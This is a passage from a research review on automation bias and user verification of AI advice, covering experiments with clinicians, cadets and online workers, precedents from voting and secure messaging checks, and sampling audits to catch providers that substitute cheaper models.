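The effort of dealing with an error can also discourage people from reporting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves so that they could control the errors.

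They varied three things at random:

- Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Workers who had to enter a correction accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the correct ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. Having to find the right figure may have shown some workers that the AI's figure was correct.

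The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistakes people made more than the number. In a clinic, one kind may be much more harmful than the other. If clinicians must fill in a form each time they override the chatbot, they may make fewer needless overrides but also accept dangerous advice more often.

The bonus had no consistent effect, but it averaged only 7.5 pence per eligible worker, so the result doesn't show that larger incentives would fail. The first three figures made no difference either, which counts against the idea that people become complacent after a few correct answers. But three is a short run, and the task had only ten tables.

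Workers who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptical workers were more accurate overall but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the workers took.

The type of error mattered far more than any of the three changes. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. In the clinic example, a check that caught 31% of errors would be worth $7.75 at a 5% error rate, less than its $10 cost.

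### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system, which was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for a certain kind of DNA test.

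In 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the experts followed the AI across the 25% treatment threshold 67 times, going from right to wrong in 38 cases and from wrong to right in 29. Yet their estimates were closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Help that improves the average estimate can still do harm near a treatment threshold.

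The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of the 560 estimates. The rate would be higher if it included only the cases in which the AI was wrong. But no group repeated the task without AI, so some experts might have made harmful changes anyway when they looked at the same image again.

A ten-second limit made harmful changes more serious but not more frequent. The average error in these cases was 27.8 percentage points with the limit and 19.4 without it. Experts also moved further towards the AI's estimates under time pressure, though more experienced experts moved less.

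According to NEJM Clinician, a randomised trial in Pakistan gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, who could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free written suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, measures automation bias by the gap between the groups.

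Automation bias may not explain the whole gap, because the correct suggestions could have raised the other group's scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study with the same problem. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

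Incorrect AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

### Rejecting correct advice

People also ignore good advice from AI. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the experts in their study were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first estimates, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers did not consider automation bias the main influence on the experts' decisions.

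Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

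In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice at much higher rates, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

The true difference is probably much smaller. The paper says it counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its percentages for cadets seem to include every easier round with AI advice. They are based on 516 rounds. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds, so about 519 easier rounds had advice. A cadet who was right at first, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

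A rough estimate can exclude these cases. Suppose half the advice was correct and the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were in their practice rounds.

| | AI correct, cadet's first answer wrong | AI wrong, cadet's first answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 59 | 199 |
| Cadet kept the first answer | 30 | 179 |
| Cadet switched to the AI's answer | 29 | 20 |

On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them and accepted about a tenth of the wrong advice. Rejecting good advice would still be the more common mistake, but with 30 cases to 20 rather than the reported 229 to 20. The cadets had less time than they would in practice, so their first answers may have been wrong more often, which would mean more real rejections.

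The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, because it also appears in an analysis limited to rounds with wrong advice. The study doesn't show that military training caused the difference, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had more experience with AI.

In a real emergency, rejecting correct information can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

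Doctors may fail to benefit from an AI's good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The scores don't show whether the physicians with access rejected the model's good suggestions or never asked the questions that would have produced them.

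*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in real consultations were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how carefully physicians checked the chatbot, since the two groups might have written similar notes anyway if its assessments were usually right.

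### When each mistake is more common

Whether users more often accept wrong replies or reject right ones depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 wrong replies in 1,000, and a trusting user accepts 80% of the wrong replies and rejects 10% of the right ones. The user accepts 40 wrong replies and rejects 95 right ones. In an experiment where half of 1,000 replies are wrong, the same user would accept 400 wrong replies and reject 50 right ones. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore make accepting wrong replies seem more common than it is in daily use.

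Counting how often clinicians wrongly accept or wrongly reject a chatbot's answers doesn't show which mistake does more harm. A clinician who rejects a correct warning but then calls the pharmacist loses a few minutes. If they act on their own mistaken belief instead, the patient may bleed, just as if the chatbot had given the wrong answer.

Whether people answer before they see the AI's answer probably matters too. The cadets and the pathologists answered first, so they had an answer of their own to compare with the AI's and perhaps to defend. A clinician who asks a chatbot first may have no answer of their own, which makes it easier to accept a wrong one. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people also tend to turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans.

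People's stake in the result may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake or expertise in the task. For these workers, L is close to zero and every minute of checking reduces their hourly pay, so accepting the AI's answer may be sensible. Those five studies probably exaggerate how readily a specialist would accept wrong advice about a real patient. But expertise alone does not prevent automation bias, since even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography study got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

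## Do explanations, sources and warnings make people check better?

Explanations help people check better only when they make errors easy to see. Most do not, and some make wrong advice more convincing. In experiments, links to sources have reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have had little effect.

### What an explanation has to do

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to follow an AI's advice only so far as it lets them verify that advice. Their example is an AI that says a large maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze, which may mean trying every turning. If the AI draws its route, the person can just check whether the line crosses a wall. Counterexamples to a neural network's specification are also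 slow to find but quick to check.

The drawn line can confirm that there is a way through, but it can't rule one out. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's route is wrong, but there may be another. The drawing would also help much less if the question were which of three exits is nearest, because the person would still have to find routes to the other two.

A chart of feature-importance scores describes only how the AI reached its advice. Suppose an AI rates a patient's risk of bleeding as low, and a chart shows that it relied mostly on age and blood pressure. Even if the chart accurately shows what the AI relied on, the clinician can't tell from it whether the rating is right.

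Whether highlighting helps people check an AI's answer depends on the question. Fok and Weld describe an AI that calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so a reader has to read the whole review to catch the mistake. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer.

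When people can check answers easily, even a poor AI can help them. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, someone who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If they can always tell whether the AI is right, they accept its answer in those 10% of cases and solve the rest themselves:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether people working with an AI outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in none of the 21 where it did not. In the other three cases, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument but do not test it independently, because they proposed it to explain existing results and decided for themselves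 which explanations allowed verification.

### Explanations that don't allow a check

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Some judged whether beer reviews were positive, some judged book reviews the same way, and some answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of a task. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They also paid a bonus for high scores, which workers on the review tasks could not earn by simply copying the AI.

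Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, which was either highlighting of the words or phrases in a review that supported the answer or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations didn't help significantly on the other two tasks either.

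Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions but raised their accuracy by 5% on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews and so learned to rely on it less.

They also had the AI argue for its second choice whenever it was unsure. People then agreed with its first choice less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

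### Explanations that make a check cheap

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that people could verify. In five experiments with 731 online workers, participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested one and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

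In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium-sized ones. A person can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a route, so the explanation saves little effort. It saves a lot of effort in a large maze, which makes checking more likely to be worthwhile under the rule for when to check.

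In other experiments in the series, explanations reduced over-reliance more when they took less effort to understand. A highlighted line, for instance, is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more for correct answers. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study, by contrast, could earn only a small bonus.

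Participants in the study had an advantage that chatbot users often lack, because every wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. A chatbot might say that warfarin and ibuprofen don't interact "because the two drugs belong to different classes". They do belong to different classes, but drugs in different classes can still interact, and a user needs some knowledge of pharmacology to spot the mistake.

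### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to make people stop and think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, and a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think:

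- They decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Designs that prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
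| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this loss cancelled most of the gain. The pathologists and cadets who answered before seeing an AI's advice also rejected much correct advice.

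The figures combine all three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is what helps. People rated these designs as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately, but not as more difficult. The designs worked best for people who enjoy demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement in 11% of their answers, up from 2%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

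Participants would have removed the right ingredient 75% of the time if they had accepted every AI suggestion, compared with the 57% they achieved with the designs meant to make them think. Fok and Weld argue that relying on an AI is appropriate when it is more likely to be right than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. By that standard, many participants who "over-relied" on the AI were acting sensibly.

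### Sources beside a chatbot's answer

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI errors, many of them involving language models. It found that features that made answers easier to check had more reliable effects than other features. The review cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people used a language model to answer factual questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or contained a noticeable inconsistency. Explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions.

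A cited source may not support the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which an answer based on retrieved evidence can fail. The model may misstate the evidence, the software may have retrieved the wrong evidence, or the evidence itself may be false. If an answer about ibuprofen tablets cites an article about ibuprofen gel, the evidence is wrong, but a clinician will notice only by opening the article. Until then, the citation looks the same as a relevant one, and the clinician might trust it just as much.

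Lee and colleagues built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. Six people with experience in food science tried it, and some traced discrepancies back to the evidence or to how the software had interpreted their question. The participants could not detect that a fact was missing unless they already knew it. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether seeing the evidence first prevents errors.

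### When searching is one click away

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot whose initial answers were right on three and wrong on three. A button opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

Most participants (87%) tried to check at least once, but this includes people who only sent another message to the same chatbot. About 72% opened an outside page at least once, and between 62% and 64% did on any given question. Checking was largely a personal habit, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

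People were no more likely to open another page when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. If they had noticed which answers were doubtful, they would have checked those more often. Trust mattered more, since people who trusted chatbots were less likely to consult other sources. People were also more likely to agree with a chatbot's wrong answer if it used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!"

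Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict, and when the chatbot was wrong, they had it give the most common misleading answer. For example, they asked which non-primates were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants, which many sources also give. Someone checking that answer could easily find a page that agreed with it. A search would be more useful for checking whether warfarin can be taken with ibuprofen, because standard references warn against the combination.

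People who consulted other AI systems more often were more accurate overall, but they were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted other systems more than usual. The difference may therefore arise because more accurate people tend to consult several systems, not because consulting them helps.

These rates of checking are probably higher than in everyday life. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. The search button also encouraged them to check. People in Pew's panel, who had no such encouragement, hardly ever clicked a source in Google's AI summaries.

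### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

In a study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, Kıyak and colleagues tested the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" on medical students who were using the chatbot to make diagnoses. Students who saw the warning followed ChatGPT's advice about as much as those who did not. In another study in the review, Spearing and colleagues found that measures focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

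A general warning can't help people choose which replies to check, because it applies equally to all of them. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 50 are wrong, and a clinician who checks a wrong reply spots the error 70% of the time. If the clinician checks 100 replies at random, about five will be wrong, and the clinician will find three or four of the errors. If the software instead flags 100 doubtful replies that include 40 of the wrong ones, the clinician will find about 28 errors by checking those. The clinician might then trust the other 900 replies too much, though ten of them are wrong.

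The review found more promising results for specific warnings. When Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, the users got better at detecting errors in three kinds of task. Highlighting the uncertain words in a model's output has also changed people's behaviour. Showing a confidence score may help too, but the experiment by Bansal and colleagues can't measure how much, because everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw a score.

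Most of the reviewed studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they doubted or checked it. If people accept fewer wrong answers after a warning, they may be checking more, or they may be rejecting more answers whether right or wrong.

### Badges that certify the computation

None of the 18 studies in the review tested a badge showing that a provider had proved which model produced an answer. The user's software could check such a proof automatically, without any work from the clinician. But the badge would confirm only which model produced the answer. A clinician who saw a green tick beside a wrong answer about warfarin might think the tick meant the answer was correct, and accept advice they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers could measure this risk by showing people the same wrong answers with and without the badge and asking what they thought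 it certified.

### How the remedies compare

The table ranks the remedies from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Remedy | What experiments found | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that makes errors quick to spot | Vasconcelos and colleagues found less over-reliance in large mazes | Every wrong answer had a visible flaw |
| Links to sources | Less reliance on wrong answers | People rarely open sources in everyday use |
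| Making people decide first, wait or ask | Buçinca and colleagues found that acceptance of wrong choices fell from 64% to 48% | Overall accuracy hardly changed |
| Describing where the AI tends to fail | Better error detection in three kinds of task | Few studies have tested it |
| Showing the AI's confidence | Bansal and colleagues found higher accuracy than for people working alone | The AI's answer may account for the gain |
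| Explaining the AI's reasons without allowing a check | No significant gain in accuracy | It sometimes made wrong answers more convincing |
| A general warning | No change in how medical students took advice | It gives no clue about which answers to check |

The experiments with mazes, meals, reviews and logic questions used online tasks that took about 13 to 20 minutes, so they don't show whether the effects last. Making people stop and think may lose its effect with repetition, since the coding-agent testers who had already answered many approval requests were less likely to reject a dangerous command.

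## What happened when other technologies gave users a way to verify?

Voters, web users and messaging app users have all had working checks, but few used them without a reminder. Asking people to carry out a specific check worked much better than warning them of danger. But many people who looked at the evidence still missed what was wrong with it.

### Ballots with the wrong name on them

A ballot-marking device is a touch-screen computer that prints a voter's choices on paper. The voter then takes the paper to a scanner, which counts it. Malicious software could show the right choices on the screen but print a different name. A recount would not expose this, because the paper itself would be wrong and only the voter knows which names should be on it.

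Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, tested whether voters would notice if a machine altered their printed ballots. They modified used voting machines bought on eBay and set up a mock polling place in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants thought they were trying out a new kind of voting machine. They voted in 13 contests from the city's 2018 ballot, and the machines altered one contest on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds.

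Of the 91 people who got no reminder, 36 (40%) looked at the printout and six (6.6%) told a poll worker about the error. In a survey afterwards, only seven correctly identified the change, so at least 29 of the 36 who looked did not identify it.

The other 150 people got some kind of help. The numbers in this table follow from the percentages that Bernhard and colleagues report.

| What voters got | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
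|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 91 | 36 | 6 |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| A spoken reminder before voting | 30 | 14 | 2 |
| After printing, a poll worker said the paper was the official record | 25 | 23 | 4 |
| After printing, a poll worker asked if they had carefully reviewed each selection | 31 | 12 | 4 |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and the statement about the official record | 13 | 13 | 5 |
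| A list of candidates to vote for, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 20 | 18 |

The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. Almost everyone who heard the statement about the official record looked at the printout, but only four of the 23 who looked reported a problem. That rate, about one in six, was the same as in the group without help. Reporting was much more common when voters also had a list to compare with the printout. Five of the 13 people who had a list and heard the statement told a poll worker, as did 18 of the 21 who had a list and heard the question about reviewing. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a statistically significant increase in reporting only for the list combined with the question.

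The list may have worked partly because the researchers chose its candidates at random, and participants may therefore have taken extra care to follow instructions. Voters who bring their own list might check against it less closely.

### Could voters find the errors if they tried?

Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, tested whether people can find errors, separately from whether they usually look for them. They gave 64 people a list of candidates and told them in advance to find any differences between the list and the printout. Participants judged 1,440 contests and made four mistakes.

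That figure slightly overstates how well they did, because most contests were unaltered. The design implies about 224 altered contests, so someone who never marked an error would have been right about 84% of the time. But participants found nearly 99% of the alterations, missing only three. They took 57 seconds on average to check a ballot with five contests and almost four minutes for one with 40.

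In an earlier experiment, people were much more likely to check their printed ballots when reminded to. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, gave 108 people altered printouts without telling them about the alterations. Among those who got no instructions, 2% examined the printout, compared with 44% of those who got both written and spoken reminders. Of the 25 people who examined it, 19 found at least one change. The researchers concluded that the main problem was getting voters to look.

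The Michigan results suggest that voters need to check their printouts carefully, not just look at them. In the 2020 experiment, about half the printouts had changes in 40% of the contests, and voters succeeded if they found any one of them. A quick glance could be enough for that, but it would often miss a single wrong name among 13. Voters can find such an error by comparing the ballot line by line, but few do so unless asked.

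Noticing an error does not always lead to a complaint. In the Michigan survey, 44 people mentioned a discrepancy, and five of them thought they might have caused it themselves. Three participants worried that they would not know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election.

### Checking an online vote with a phone

Estonians have been able to vote over the internet since 2005. A virus on a voter's computer could show the chosen candidate on the screen while sending a vote for another. Since 2013, voters have been able to use a phone to check for this:

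1. After the person votes, the computer displays a QR code. The code identifies the vote and contains the random number that the computer used to encrypt it.
2. An app on the phone scans the code and fetches the encrypted vote from the election server.
3. In the original design, the app encrypts each candidate's number with the same random number until the result matches the stored vote.
4. The app displays the matching candidate, and the voter checks that it is the right one.

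An attacker would have to control both the phone and the computer to hide a changed vote from a voter who checks. A voter who sees the wrong name can vote again from another computer, because only the last online vote counts.

*Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia*, by Heiberg and Willemson, reports that voters checked 3.43% of online votes in the 2013 local elections and 4.04% in the 2014 European election. Nearly 10% of online voters used the check in the 2024 European election, a record at the time, according to *I-voting*, a page from RIA, the state agency that runs the vote-collection server. The check was still optional in 2025, and voters who wanted to use it were told to install a separate app on an Android or iOS device, according to a September guide from the official election website, valimised.ee (2025).

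These rates come from real elections, and officials can count the checks because the phone has to contact the server. Heiberg, Parsovs and Willemson also used server logs to study irregular sessions, including failed checks, in *Log Analysis of Estonian Internet Voting 2013–2014*. But the logs can't show whether voters carefully compared the name on the phone with their choice, so the 10% is an upper limit on the share of online voters who would have caught a changed vote this way.

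Most Estonians seem to trust online voting without checking their own votes. Solvak (2019) reports in *Online Elections* that, on average, nearly 70% trusted it between 2005 and 2019. Some may rely on officials or other voters to find problems, and one person's check has little effect on the next election's result. Others may never have heard of the app for checking votes.

### A badge beside the web address

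A website uses a certificate to prove to a browser that it controls its web address. This doesn't prove who runs the site, so a criminal can get a valid certificate for an address that resembles a bank's. Before granting an extended validation certificate, the issuing company also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. Google's Chrome browser used to display that organisation's name beside the address. A customer on a fake banking page could have noticed that the bank's name was missing.

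*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in which Google removed the badge. The experiment was far larger than any earlier study of the badge and the first to observe people during normal browsing. Most measures of their behaviour did not change. In separate surveys, the researchers tested 14 ways for browsers to display the badge and the web address, and none significantly improved people's understanding of a login page's identity or security.

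People in the field experiment may have had good reasons to log in without the badge, such as recognising their bank's address, so the experiment doesn't show how each person would have reacted to a fake site. But if many people had relied on the badge, its disappearance should have made at least some of them hesitate.

*Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, August 2019) announced that Chrome 77 would move the badge out of the address bar, so users would have to click the lock icon to see it. The Chrome team had concluded that people still entered passwords and card numbers when the badge was missing. The team also objected that the badge took up space and sometimes displayed confusing company names. Apple had made a similar change to Safari in 2018.

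### Comparing safety numbers

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Each phone needs the other person's encryption key, which it normally gets from the company's server. The company, or a hacker who controlled the server, could send each phone a false key, then read the messages and pass them on. Users can detect this by comparing a safety number, a code computed from both people's keys. They can read it to each other over the phone or scan a QR code when they meet. If the numbers match, nobody has substituted a key.

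Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested this check in *Is that you, Alice?* with 36 pairs of people using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. The task was to send a credit card number to a partner, according to *How secure are your messages?*, an article from BYU, the researchers' university. In the first phase, the researchers warned participants about possible threats and encouraged them to keep their messages confidential. Only 14% found and completed the check. Some others invented their own, such as asking their partner about a shared experience. That might expose a stranger pretending to be the partner, but not someone secretly reading and forwarding the messages, who would pass the question on to the real partner.

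In the second phase, the researchers also explained the importance of the app's own check, and the success rate rose to 79% overall and 96% for Viber. The explanation may not account for all of the increase, because participants had already practised in the first phase. They needed an average of 11 minutes, and the study could not establish whether they understood what the check protected them from.

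In *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2018) then redesigned the check in Signal, another encrypted messaging app. Their version prompted people to make the check and simplified the steps. Thirty pairs tested the app without any training. Those with the new version found and completed the check faster, but many participants remained unsure what it was for. The researchers' long-term aim was to make the check automatic, and Signal has since introduced an automatic alternative.

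### Why people used some checks more than others

| | Printed ballot | Estonian online vote | Website badge | Safety number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Read a page of choices | Install an app and scan a code | Glance at the address bar | About 11 minutes in the 2017 study |
| Prompt | None, a sign or a poll worker | Optional step in the voters' guide | None | A warning about threats, then an explanation of the check |
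| What the user could lose | A vote | A vote | A password or money | Private messages |
| What to do if the check fails | Tell a poll worker, though some voters were unsure | Vote again | Leave the site, though the browser gives no warning | Stop and use another way to communicate |
| Use | 40% looked and 6.6% reported the error | 3.4% in 2013, nearly 10% in 2024 | Removing it changed little | 14% after the warning, 79% after the explanation |

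The badge took almost no effort to check, yet removing it had little effect, so making a check easy is not enough. The percentages in the table measure different things, and the technologies differ in several ways, so comparisons within a single experiment are more reliable. Those comparisons suggest that prompting people makes them more likely to check. A useful prompt tells people what to check while they can still check it, as when a poll worker speaks to a voter who is holding the printout.

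People did not always check even when the stakes were high, and they still entered passwords and card numbers when the badge was missing. But participants in the laboratory studies had little of their own to lose, so those studies may underestimate how often people would check in real life.

An individual voter may be reasonable to skip the check. Suppose a voter values their vote at $100 and thinks there is one chance in 10,000 that the machine has altered it. Even a check that finds 99% of alterations is worth only about one cent to that voter, much less than a minute of their time is worth. The check may still be worth doing for the sake of other voters, because one report can lead officials to inspect a machine that many people have used.

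### What carries over to AI

A voter already knows the right answer, but someone who asks an AI system a question usually does not. The people who found nearly 99% of the altered contests only had to compare two lists. A clinician checking a reply about warfarin and ibuprofen has to find a reliable source and work out whether it applies to the patient, so even a careful clinician will probably miss more errors than a careful voter. A clinician who decides on an answer before asking the chatbot is the closest match to the voter with a list.

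Checking AI output is also more worthwhile than checking a ballot, because altered ballots are presumably very rare, while a chatbot may give wrong answers often enough for an individual user to benefit from checking. Low use of the Estonian app therefore doesn't mean that equally few clinicians would check a doubtful reply about a patient.

Prompts to verify may work less well for AI than for voting. People vote only occasionally, so they rarely hear a poll worker's question, but a clinician might see the same prompt 50 times a day and start to ignore it.

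The website badge and the safety number are closer precedents than the ballot for a proof of which model produced a reply. Users can't judge the mathematics, just as they can't inspect an encryption key, so they have to rely on software to make the comparison. The badge experiment suggests that if the software only displays a tick, many people would carry on when the tick is missing. Apple's devices avoid this problem by refusing to send a request to a server that fails the check.

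A clinic can also decide beforehand what staff should do when a check fails. A clinician who sees only "verification failed" may blame their own question and ask the chatbot again, much as some voters blamed themselves for the altered ballot. An instruction to call the pharmacist would be safer, though none of these experiments tested how much such an instruction helps.

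## Can a few auditors, or software, check on everyone's behalf?

In delegated verification, auditors, other users or software do the checking on a user's behalf. A few auditors can catch a provider that cheats regularly, even if they check only a small share of its replies. They can do much less about one wrong answer to one patient, because they will probably never see it. Software can check every reply, but AI checkers often make the same mistakes as the models they check. People who rely on these checkers may also lose the skill to check for themselves.

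### Why a small sample can be enough

Suppose an auditor checks a random share f of a provider's replies, and a check always exposes a substituted model. If the provider substitutes the model k times, the chance that it escapes every check is (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>, so

chance of catching at least one substitution = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

If an auditor checks 1% of replies and a provider cheats 300 times, the auditor has about a 95% chance of catching at least one instance. If the provider cheats only ten times, the chance is just under 10%.

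The number of checks needed depends on the share of replies the provider substitutes, not on the size of the service. If it substitutes one reply in ten, 29 reliable checks give a 95% chance of catching it, whether the service sends a million replies or a billion. Less reliable tests need more checks. Guo and colleagues consider a test that detects only 1% of substituted replies. Each random check then has a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1 × 0.01) of catching this provider, so a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks.

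That calculation leaves out false alarms. To allow for them, Guo and colleagues suggest checking 3,000 replies a day and rejecting the provider only if at least four fail. They estimate that this rule would reject an honest provider on fewer than one day in ten million and the cheating provider on at least 30% of days. The cheating provider would therefore very likely be caught within a month.

Such audits can also cover claims that customers cannot check. A provider could charge for more hidden reasoning tokens than the model wrote, and the customer would see the same reply. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that their method would detect this, but they did not test it separately.

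### When cheating stops paying

An audit can deter cheating if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

f × penalty > gain from cheating

If a cheaper model saves one cent per reply and the auditor checks 1% of replies, the penalty for each substitution it finds must be more than $1.

Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, work out a similar rule for a network in which strangers' computers run AI models for payment. With probability p, the software sends the same question to another server and compares the two replies. Honesty pays if

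p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

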